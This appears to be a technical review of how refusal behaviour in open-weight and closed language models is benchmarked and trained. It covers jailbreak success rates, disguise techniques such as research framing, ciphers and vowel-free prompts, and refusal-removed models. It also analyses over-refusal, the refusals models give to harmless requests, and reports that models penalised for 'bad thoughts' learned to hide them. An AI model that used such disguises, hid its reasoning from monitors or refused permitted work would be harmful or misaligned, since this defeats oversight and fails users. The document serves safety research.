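A RefusalBench score is also not quite a compliance rate, because three of the test's 32 categories are scored in reverse, so refusals in them raise the score. If the prompts were spread evenly, those three categories would contain about 16 of them, and a model that refused everything would score about 9. gpt-oss-120b scored lower than that, so either those categories have fewer prompts or the grader did not count all of the model's replies in them as refusals. For instance, it might not have counted a kind reply to a suicidal user that included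 a helpline number.

The scores do show how much post-training can change refusal behavior. Nous Research built the largest Hermes 4 from Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta's version of that model scored 35 points lower. The smallest Hermes 4, built from Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, was the most permissive of the three, scoring 74.3 in reasoning mode, while Alibaba's version scored 42.2.

#### Asking again

A model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time, because the software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Someone running an open-weight model can retry a request as many times as they like without anyone noticing. Testing each request once measures how the model treats a casual user, but testers have to repeat each request to learn what a persistent user can get.

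Arena ran each of its 735 harmful requests five times on each model. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once with 28.8% of requests. For the most permissive model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, these figures were 44.2% and 68.3%.

These increases are smaller than they would be if every request were equally likely to succeed. With a 15% chance of success on each try, all five tries would fail about 44% of the time (0.85⁵), and at least one would succeed about 56% of the time. Arena observed roughly half that success rate. Compliance must therefore be concentrated in some requests that work repeatedly, while many others fail every time.

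Part of this concentration comes from averaging strict and permissive models together, but MiniMax's result concerns a single model. If every request had a 44.2% chance of succeeding on each try, about 95% would succeed at least once in five tries. The observed figure was 68.3%, so even within one model, some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Requests that succeeded at least once did so in about 65% of runs on average (44.2 / 68.3).

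A model that complied at random with 15% of all requests would be hard to fix, because any request might succeed. If the failures cluster, a developer can look for what the successful requests have in common and write training examples for those cases. The developer could start with Arena's figures, which show that the models complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests.

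Attackers can also change the wording between tries, which Arena's test didn't allow. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards, and it publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the November 2026 contest, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, or about one in 330. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from NVIDIA's mostly open-weight family, was the easiest, at 11.4%, or about one in nine. Even the lower rate matters, because software can make 330 attempts in an afternoon.

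### What a single score hides

Anyone who combines results on harmful and harmless requests in one score must decide which error is worse. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index that covers 56 models. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. It uses versions of four public tests, including Fortress and OR-Bench, and a fifth test that tries common techniques for getting around refusals.

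The weighting can change which model scores higher. In a hypothetical example, model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80% and answers 95%. If refusals count twice as much as answers, B scores 85 and A scores 83. If they count four times as much, A scores 88 and B scores 83. A hospital and a novelist would want different weights, so each should look at the two rates separately.

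Artificial Analysis defends its weighting by pointing to the harms it chose. The first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the index easier to accept. Even Nous Research, which trains its own models to refuse little, supports the risk taxonomy published with it. But the choice also makes the index less useful to developers for assessing disputed requests, where policies differ most.

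An average over subjects can hide a failure in one of them. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reported average safety scores for individual models between 52.4% and 86.2%. Across models, the mean was 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Tech Against Terrorism found a similar gap within the one subject it tested. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Developers seem to have trained their models most heavily on the best-known dangers.

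The stated purpose of a request can matter as much as its subject. When Tech Against Terrorism presented a request as research without changing its technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A test that used only openly malicious requests would have made these models look much safer than they are, because malicious users can lie about their purpose. Refusing all such requests, however, would also turn away some real researchers.

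Two good tests can rank the same models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 look about equally strict on RefusalBench, at 17.0 and 16.7, but their risk scores on Fortress are 24.37 and 74.39. The two tests may have used different releases of R1, but their designs also differ. RefusalBench counts refusals of plain requests, while Fortress uses prompts built to get past safeguards and measures the detail in the answers. A model could recognise an obvious harmful request and still answer a disguised one. MiniMax's models show a similar reversal, with one ranking close to the safest in the terrorism pilot and M3.1 Flash ranking as the most permissive in Arena's agent test.

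MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists prompt sampling, grader errors and varying answers to the same prompt as sources of uncertainty in its own results. It also warns that a good grade means only that a model appears at least as safe as other models available today. A model could therefore get the best grade and still answer a harmful request, if all the other models answer it too.

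### Whether open-weight models refuse less

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models did worst in a new comparison of how models behave as agents. Gray Swan's published results partly agree. The easiest model to break in its November contest came from an open-weight family, and the newest closed models do well on its private tests. In its test of chemical-weapons safeguards, a single attempt broke GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%.

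The gap between particular models can be very wide. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. This is strong evidence about these two models, but the test had no separate set of harmless tasks. Some of Claude's refusals would have been false refusals if a defender or a biologist had sent the same tasks.

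Tech Against Terrorism came to a different conclusion: "Open versus closed was not the dividing line." The two safest families in its pilot were Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight family from Abu Dhabi. The lowest-ranked models were two from Mistral and two open models from which other people had deliberately removed the refusals. Those two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Including them lowers the average for open models, but their results aren't evidence of how the original developers trained them. The pilot also included only four closed models, too few to establish that open and closed models are equally safe.

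In a broader comparison from 2025, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI monitored models from 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* likewise reports that open and closed models had similar safety levels overall, though open models scored notably lower on biology. On Fortress, the open Llama 3.1 405B came close to OpenAI's closed o1 on both kinds of error. On RefusalBench, OpenAI's two open models were the strictest listed, ahead of its closed GPT-5.

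Newer Fortress scores suggest that the best open models are not far behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a risk score of 18.65 ± 1.76, compared with 15.60 ± 1.92 for Claude Fable 5.2. This difference is small compared with the spread among open models in Arena's test, where Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% of runs and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Open models can have strong trained refusals, and the effort a developer puts into them appears to matter more than whether the weights are published.

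Comparisons between open and closed models also tend to measure different things for each. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers and tests closed models through their developers' services. This fairly represents what a determined attacker would face, but it means that only the closed models' results include their hosts' filters. A developer cannot use such a comparison to learn whether its refusal training is as good as Anthropic's, because nobody outside Anthropic can run Claude without the company's safeguards.

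## Training refusals with examples and preferences

Once a developer has a policy and a set of tests, training usually follows the same steps: collect requests, write the answers the model should give, mix these examples into the rest of the training data, train, and run the tests again. Ai2, the developer of OLMo, built its Tülu 3 models on Llama 3.1, which is also the base of Hermes 3. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes each step, and Ai2 released the data, the code and a copy of the model after every stage, so outsiders can check which stages strengthened the refusals and which weakened them.

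### Collecting requests and writing answers

Safety data that contains only harmful requests can teach a model to refuse harmless ones too. Suppose one example asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the example answer refuses. A model can fit that example by refusing every question about dogs and poison, including those from worried dog owners. To discourage this, the developer adds a similar but harmless question, such as which garden plants are poisonous to dogs, with an answer that lists the plants.

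Ai2 took its safety examples from three collections, including 50,000 prompts each from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. According to *WildGuard* (2024), the full WildGuardMix training set has 86,759 items and covers harmful and harmless requests, both direct and disguised. Some of the requests come from real users, some from human annotators and some from language models. The WildJailbreak prompts include many jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, compared it with other safety datasets on an earlier Tülu model and reported the best safety results with WildJailbreak.

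The third collection, CoCoNot, supplied 10,983 prompts. It covers unsafe requests and others that a model should not simply carry out, such as those that lack necessary information or treat the model as human. It also includes harmless contrasting prompts, and Lambert and colleagues found that such prompts helped prevent false refusals.

For the answers, Ai2 kept existing ones that a person or a leading model had written. The answers in WildGuardMix came from a weaker model, so Ai2 had GPT-4o write new ones. Using GPT-4o is much cheaper than writing 50,000 answers by hand, but it copies GPT-4o's judgement about what to refuse, which is the problem Hartford found in WizardLM's data. A developer with a different policy would need to give the answering model that policy and check a sample of the results.

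Before training, Ai2 removed prompts that also appeared in its tests, because a model can pass a test by memorising it. The team searched for shared runs of eight tokens and treated a test prompt as leaked if such runs covered more than half of it. They removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix.

The three safety collections made up about 12% of the 939,344 prompts in the SFT data. To choose the mix, Ai2 first found the best data for each skill separately, combined these datasets, and then added or removed datasets to improve weak skills. When Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data, its average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Every other score, including those for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, moved by less than two points.

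The model without safety data still scored 74.7, partly because two of the tests also give credit for answering harmless requests. The remaining training data probably contained some refusals too, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote many of its answers. A developer who wants a permissive model has to search the whole dataset for refusals, not only the part labelled "safety".

### What the training rewards

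A loss is a number that training tries to reduce by adjusting the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *N* for the number of examples. Each example *i* consists of a request *xᵢ* and the answer *yᵢ* that the developer wants. *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*; θ) is the probability that the model responds to *xᵢ* with exactly *yᵢ*, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all the examples. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token adds its own term to the loss. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11.

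This loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to each word of the example answer, whether or not that answer is a refusal. It uses no examples of wrong answers, so a developer can show the model a good reply to the question about garden plants but can't directly mark a refusal of that question as worse.

A preference loss can do this. For one pair of answers, the DPO loss is

*L*(θ) = −log σ(β (log *r*₊ − log *r*₋))

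The ratio *r*₊ is the probability of the preferred answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the frozen earlier copy. If *r*₊ is 2, training has made that answer twice as likely. The ratio *r*₋ is defined the same way for the rejected answer. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β to set how strongly the loss responds to a change in the two ratios.

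At the start of training, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss falls to 0.22 with β set to 1. For a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, the developer reverses the pair, so the answer is preferred to the refusal.

DPO rewards only a wider gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers. Its loss can fall even if both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. A model may therefore move away from a harmful answer without moving towards the refusal in the data. ORPO guards against this because its objective also includes the SFT loss.

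Length also matters, because a refusal is usually much shorter than the answer it replaces. Ai2 used a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. In an early trial of several preference methods, only this version raised the starting model's average score.

The computing costs were modest. SFT for the 8-billion-parameter model took six hours on 32 GPUs, and DPO took ten hours on eight.

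### How later stages weakened refusals

After DPO, Ai2 used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's safety scores after each stage. Higher scores are better.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Do Anything Now (harmful requests inside jailbreaks) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
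| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Average of all six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Most of the loss was on disguised requests. The XSTest score improved slightly, probably because the model refused fewer of the benchmark's harmless prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with its score falling from 94.4 to 88.3, while the largest model lost only one point.

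The way Ai2 built its preference pairs may explain much of the decline. GPT-4o rated the candidate answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harm. A full answer to a dangerous request could therefore score higher than a refusal, and DPO would then train the model to answer rather than refuse. To preserve refusals at this stage, a developer could add a rating for harm or build the pairs for harmful requests separately.

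Even after the decline, Tülu 3 refused 97.8% of HarmBench's requests at 70 billion parameters, while Hermes 3 refused 54.7% at the same size. Hermes 3 refused that many even though Nous Research had filtered refusals out of its data.

Tülu 3's safety scores are probably somewhat too high. Two of the six safety tests come from the same projects as its training data, and a classifier trained on WildGuardMix graded the answers. Lambert and colleagues held back a second set of tests for other skills until the models were finished, but not for safety.

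#### Refusals across OLMo 3's checkpoints

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar sequence of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning for two versions of Ai2's later OLMo 3 model: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons first. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, outside researchers Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve checkpoints, the copies of the model that Ai2 saved and released during training. They sent each checkpoint the harmful requests from two public tests. The table shows the share of final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe.

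| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers, as it did in Tülu 3. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The final Instruct model gave unsafe answers to AILuminate's requests about twice as often as the SFT checkpoint. Latif and colleagues did not count false refusals at each stage, so some of this increase may have come with fewer refusals of harmless requests.

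Ai2 also released experimental versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3%, for one trained to follow precise instructions, to 55.7%, for one trained on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Training for an unrelated goal can therefore make a model's responses to harmful requests safer or less safe, so a developer needs to repeat the refusal tests after every training stage, including those with no safety data.

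### Three training methods compared

Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 went through SFT and then preference training, so it is hard to tell what each method does alone. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained separate copies of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One copy of each model received ordinary SFT. A second received SFT on answers that begin with GPT-4o's reasoning about whether the request is safe. A third received ORPO.

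They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, using 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which presents the same harmful requests directly and in six disguises. A guard model judged these answers. To measure false refusals, they used the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. Lower figures are better in every column.

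| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
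| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

After ordinary SFT, Llama refused well over half of the harmless prompts and still complied with a third of the StrongREJECT attacks. When a role-play disguised the harmful request, 65% of attacks succeeded. For Llama, ORPO was the best of the three methods on every measure.

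The choice of method is less clear for the other two models, Gemma and Qwen. With Gemma, ORPO stopped almost every attack but led to nearly as many false refusals as ordinary SFT, while SFT with reasoning led to almost none. With Qwen, the two methods performed about equally well on StrongREJECT, but SFT with reasoning led to fewer false refusals. Unlike the other models, Qwen often answered harmful requests written in code or without vowels. Even after ORPO, 18.3% of the requests without vowels succeeded, and these account for most of the ORPO-trained model's failures on StrongREJECT.

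Adding reasoning to the examples helped much less against WildJailbreak than against StrongREJECT. For Llama, it cut successful StrongREJECT attacks by four-fifths but successful WildJailbreak attacks by 2.5 percentage points.

The training data also favours ORPO, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as matched. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety prompts from a dataset called BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they built a set of 11,179 prompts for it from the original BeaverTails data. The ORPO models thus appear to have trained on nearly three times as many safety examples and no ordinary instructions. Those extra examples, rather than the loss, may explain some of ORPO's success against attacks.

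The missing instructions may also have reduced the ORPO models' general ability. On 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after SFT with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO. With so few questions, a gap of seven points could be partly due to chance.

The counts of false refusals are imprecise, partly because the phrase search also counts hedged compliance as refusal. In a separate check, Nguyen and colleagues ran the Gemma ORPO model twice on 256 harmless prompts with the same settings, and 18 of its answers changed from refusal to compliance. Such variation is far too small to explain Gemma's gap between 0.8% and 31.6%, but it could explain a gap of a few points.

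### Measuring refusal inside the model

Counting refusals shows what a model does, but researchers can also measure how it represents the requests it refuses. At each layer, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, each list has 2,048 numbers. To find the refusal direction, researchers record the activations at the point where the answer is about to begin, and subtract one average from another:

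ρ = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The first average, μ(harmful), covers harmful requests the model refuses, and the second covers harmless requests it answers. The result, ρ, is also a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a direction. They can compute it for two checkpoints and compare the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Tülu 3 checkpoint after SFT and with Meta's Instruct model. The base model refused 21% of a set of plainly harmful requests, the SFT checkpoint 99% and Meta's model 98%, so refusal of such requests was almost complete after SFT alone. All three models refused at most 1% of a set of harmless requests, but these were ordinary instructions rather than requests that look harmful, so the test could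 not have revealed many false refusals.

The base model's refusal direction had very little similarity to those in the two trained models. Du and colleagues also used the same method to compute a direction from true and false statements, and post-training hardly changed it. Post-training thus seems to preserve the model's representation of truth but rebuild much of its representation of refusal.

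The subtraction captures everything that differs between the two sets of requests, including their subjects and vocabulary. In a base model that answers most harmful requests, the result may instead mainly reflect a difference in subject, such as bombs versus cooking.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examines whether the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B originates in the SFT loss. It calculates how training on the first token of a refusal changes the model's activations, and finds that these changes partly match the finished model's refusal direction. Most refusals in training data begin in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry". Each of these examples moves the activations towards the same first token, so thousands of refusals on unrelated subjects strengthen one shared pattern.

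Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the training signal. For the first tokens of the refusals, it equals 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, and 4 if four first tokens are equally common. A developer can therefore spread out the training signal by varying how the example refusals begin.

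The training method also affects the refusal direction. In all three base models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, SFT and ORPO produced directions that resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning. This suggests that models learn a different way of reaching a refusal from the reasoning examples. Part of the difference may arise because a model trained on those examples often starts its answer with reasoning instead of the refusal.

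### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A model may refuse some lookalikes even when the developer has labeled all of them correctly. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) trace this to how training combines examples. Each example produces a gradient, which lists how changing each weight would affect the loss, and training uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Two examples with similar gradients therefore change the model in similar ways.

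In Llama-2-7B-Chat, gradients from harmful examples were very similar to one another, so their effects add up. The similarity presumably comes from the repetitive refusals in the answers. Gradients from ordinary harmless examples pointed in many directions and had little in common with the harmful ones. Gradients from harmless examples that resemble harmful ones fell in between.

The effect on a lookalike *x* depends on how much the model prefers refusing it:

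*m* = log *p*(refusal | *x*) − log *p*(helpful answer | *x*)

Let *g* be the average gradient from the harmful examples. Let *g*ᵣ be the gradient that would train the model to refuse *x*, and *g*ₐ the gradient that would train it to answer. After one small training step of size η on harmful examples alone, *m* changes by about

η (*g*ᵣ · *g* − *g*ₐ · *g*)

Each product measures how far two gradients overlap. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients for the harmful examples overlapped more with those for refusing the lookalikes than with those for answering them. This makes the bracket positive. Every step that teaches the model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe therefore also makes it a little more likely to refuse a harmless question that resembles that request, and the correct examples have to keep reversing this effect.

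The model's activations for harmful requests and lookalikes were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. The model seems to represent the difference and then partly lose it before writing the answer.

Giving harmful examples less weight would be one remedy, but it could also weaken the refusals the developer wants. Chen and colleagues left those examples unchanged and instead changed how the model learns from lookalikes. Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions in the gradients from harmful examples. It then removes any part of a lookalike's gradient that lies along them, so that learning to answer the lookalike doesn't also reinforce refusal. A second loss pushes the activations for harmful requests and lookalikes apart.

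The training set contained only 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with ordinary SFT on the same kind of data for comparison. The first three columns give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, and the last gives its safety score on harmful requests. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | OR-Bench, hard subset | XSTest | OKTest | JailbreakBench safety |
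|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.5% | 80.0% | 76.0% | 96% |
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 96% |
| GOAL | 77.0% | 95.1% | 97.0% | 96% |

Ordinary SFT produced more than three-quarters of GOAL's improvement on the hard OR-Bench prompts. The easiest first step for a model that already refuses too much is therefore to train it on about a hundred harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with good answers. The training set included other prompts from OR-Bench and XSTest, which probably helped on those two tests, but none from OKTest.

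Ordinary SFT does not always reduce over-refusal. With Gemma-7B, it lowered the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that the model answered from 62.3% to 58.1%, while GOAL raised it to 70.1%. The two models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and both had already learned to refuse before the experiment. Chen and colleagues showed that GOAL can correct an overcautious model, but they did not test whether it prevents overcaution when a developer first trains a base model to refuse.

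## Training refusals into models that reason

A model that answers directly has to begin a refusal with its first words, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of words of trace before its answer, and the decision to refuse can come anywhere in that trace. When the weights are public, whoever runs the model can also read the trace, so if it contains the steps of a crime, the user gets them even when the final answer is a refusal.

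### Where the decision forms

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and two models DeepSeek made by training small Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers. The researchers took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five public benchmarks. For the test described here, they added 500 borderline prompts because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of the original ones.

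Each model wrote five reasoning traces for each prompt, then five answers from each trace, for up to 25 answers per prompt. A grader that saw only the final answers scored each from 0 (refusal) to 1 (detailed, convincing compliance). The researchers then compared the standard deviation of scores across all answers to a prompt with the average standard deviation among answers from the same trace.

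Suppose a model writes two traces for a prompt, and every answer from one trace scores 0 while every answer from the other scores 1. The standard deviation across all the answers is 0.5, but within each trace it is 0, so the choice of trace explains all the variation. If both traces led to the same mixture of 0s and 1s, the standard deviation within each would stay near 0.5.

| Model | Average score | Spread across all answers | Spread within one trace |
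|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in gpt-oss-20b. Some reduction would appear even if traces had no influence, because five answers can agree by chance. If a model complied with a prompt 10% of the time regardless of the trace, it would refuse in all five answers from a trace 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The average spread within a trace would be about a third lower than the spread across all 25 answers. Qwen3-8B's reduction of 38% is not much larger, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

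Single prompts can give clearer evidence. For one prompt, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote three reasoning traces that each led to refusal in all ten generated answers, and two that each led to full compliance in all ten. This split would almost never occur by chance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied where in the trace the outcome forms. They chose prompts whose traces led to opposite outcomes and had the model finish each trace ten times from successive points. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was mostly settled early, often after one sentence. Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led consistently to opposite outcomes. These sentences had broadly similar effects in the Qwen model that DeepSeek also distilled from R1. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became predictable more gradually.

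The researchers suggest that a model trained to imitate traces may learn what deliberation looks like without learning to do everything deliberation does. That is plausible, but gpt-oss-20b is also larger and had explicit safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distillation. It also covers only 32 prompts per model, all chosen because the trace determined the outcome.

Deciding gradually whether to refuse has a drawback in an agent. gpt-oss can call tools in the middle of its reasoning trace, so it could act before it decides to refuse, as agents did in Arena's test.

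### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse with a method that it had introduced for its closed reasoning models in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). In ordinary refusal training, a developer uses a written policy to choose or grade the example answers, but the model never sees the policy and has to infer the rules from the examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the policy itself, in five steps:

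1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model a request, with the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt. The model writes a trace that applies the policy, then an answer.
3. A second model, which can also read the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the system prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers.
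5. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to more requests, and the second model uses the policy to reward good responses.

Deleting the policy from the prompt in step 4 makes the model learn it. A trace may cite a rule on illicit behaviour that is no longer in the prompt, so the model can reproduce the trace only by learning what the rule requires. After training, it can recall the rule without a long policy in every prompt. People still have to write the policy, but they don't have to write example answers by hand.

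OpenAI published a trace in which its o1 model received a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The model decoded the message, found that the user wanted to take payments that the police could not trace, checked this against the policy and refused. A model that answers directly cannot write out the decoded message before replying.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless prompts. The comparison supports the method as a whole, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy, because o1 also reasons and GPT-4o does not.

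#### Results for gpt-oss

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers to known jailbreaks in 97.9% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the subject. It did worse on a harder test built from long conversations that resemble real use. In that test, it avoided unsafe answers about nonviolent illicit activity in 69.2% of cases, compared with 65.8% for the closed reasoning model o4-mini and 57.3% for GPT-4o. Nearly a third of its answers in that category were therefore unsafe by OpenAI's own policy, even though gpt-oss-120b is among the strictest models on RefusalBench.

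OpenAI chose not to put direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning traces of either gpt-oss model. Its earlier research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Traces that don't hide such thoughts make a model easier to monitor. But OpenAI warns that the traces may contain material that its safety policies would not allow in an answer, and tells developers to filter or summarise them before showing them to users.

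This advice protects customers when a deployer follows it, but it doesn't stop someone who runs the weights themselves from reading everything the model writes. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a model for keeping harmful content out of both its trace and its answer. This addresses the leak directly, but it may make the trace a less reliable record of why the model acted.

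### Reasoning skill without safety training

DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 samples from R1. R1 went through a later stage of reinforcement learning that used a safety grader trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for them.

A student model can learn to reason from thousands of worked problems, but it learns to refuse only to the extent that those examples include refusals. The grader used to train the teacher never scores the student's answers. DeepSeek also started the smaller Llama student from Meta's base model instead of the Instruct version, so that student never received Meta's refusal training.

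*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared five of DeepSeek's distilled models with the ordinary Instruct versions of the same models. At 7 billion parameters, the distilled version gave safe answers to 45.4% of harmful requests, compared with 80.7% for the Instruct version. The distilled version averaged 60.4% on five reasoning tests, compared with 44.9% for the Instruct version. Someone who picks a distilled model for its mathematical ability may get much weaker refusals without noticing.

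A developer can instead have a strong reasoning model write reasoning traces that apply a safety policy, then train a smaller model on them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teacher models and six student models. Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. Small teachers did more damage to their students' general ability. When Qwen2.5 14B was trained on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57%.

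The students also kept some of their old behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. They also compared each student's next-token probabilities with those of the same model before the training. The probabilities were closer on unsafe answers than on safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe answers came from behaviour the training had not replaced.

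They used this pattern to pick the one of the eight answers whose internal activations least resembled the original model's. On three tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 28% to 35%. Scores also fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal loss" of ability described in their summary. Writing eight answers takes about eight times the computing power of writing one, and anyone who runs the weights can skip the selection step.

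### Refusals with reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so testers can compare the two modes on the same weights. Teknium and colleagues did this on RefusalBench, where higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals. The last row of the table comes from the download page for a later model, Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3*.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
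|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 43.2 | 57.1 | +13.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 49.0 | 59.5 | +10.5 |
| Hermes 4 14B | 39.9 | 74.3 | +34.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.3 | 34.3 | +19.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23.4 | 42.2 | +18.8 |
| Cogito 405B | 12.1 | 15.4 | +3.3 |
| Cogito 70B | 13.3 | 15.3 | +2.0 |
| Hermes 4.3 36B | 74.6 | 72.3 | −2.3 |

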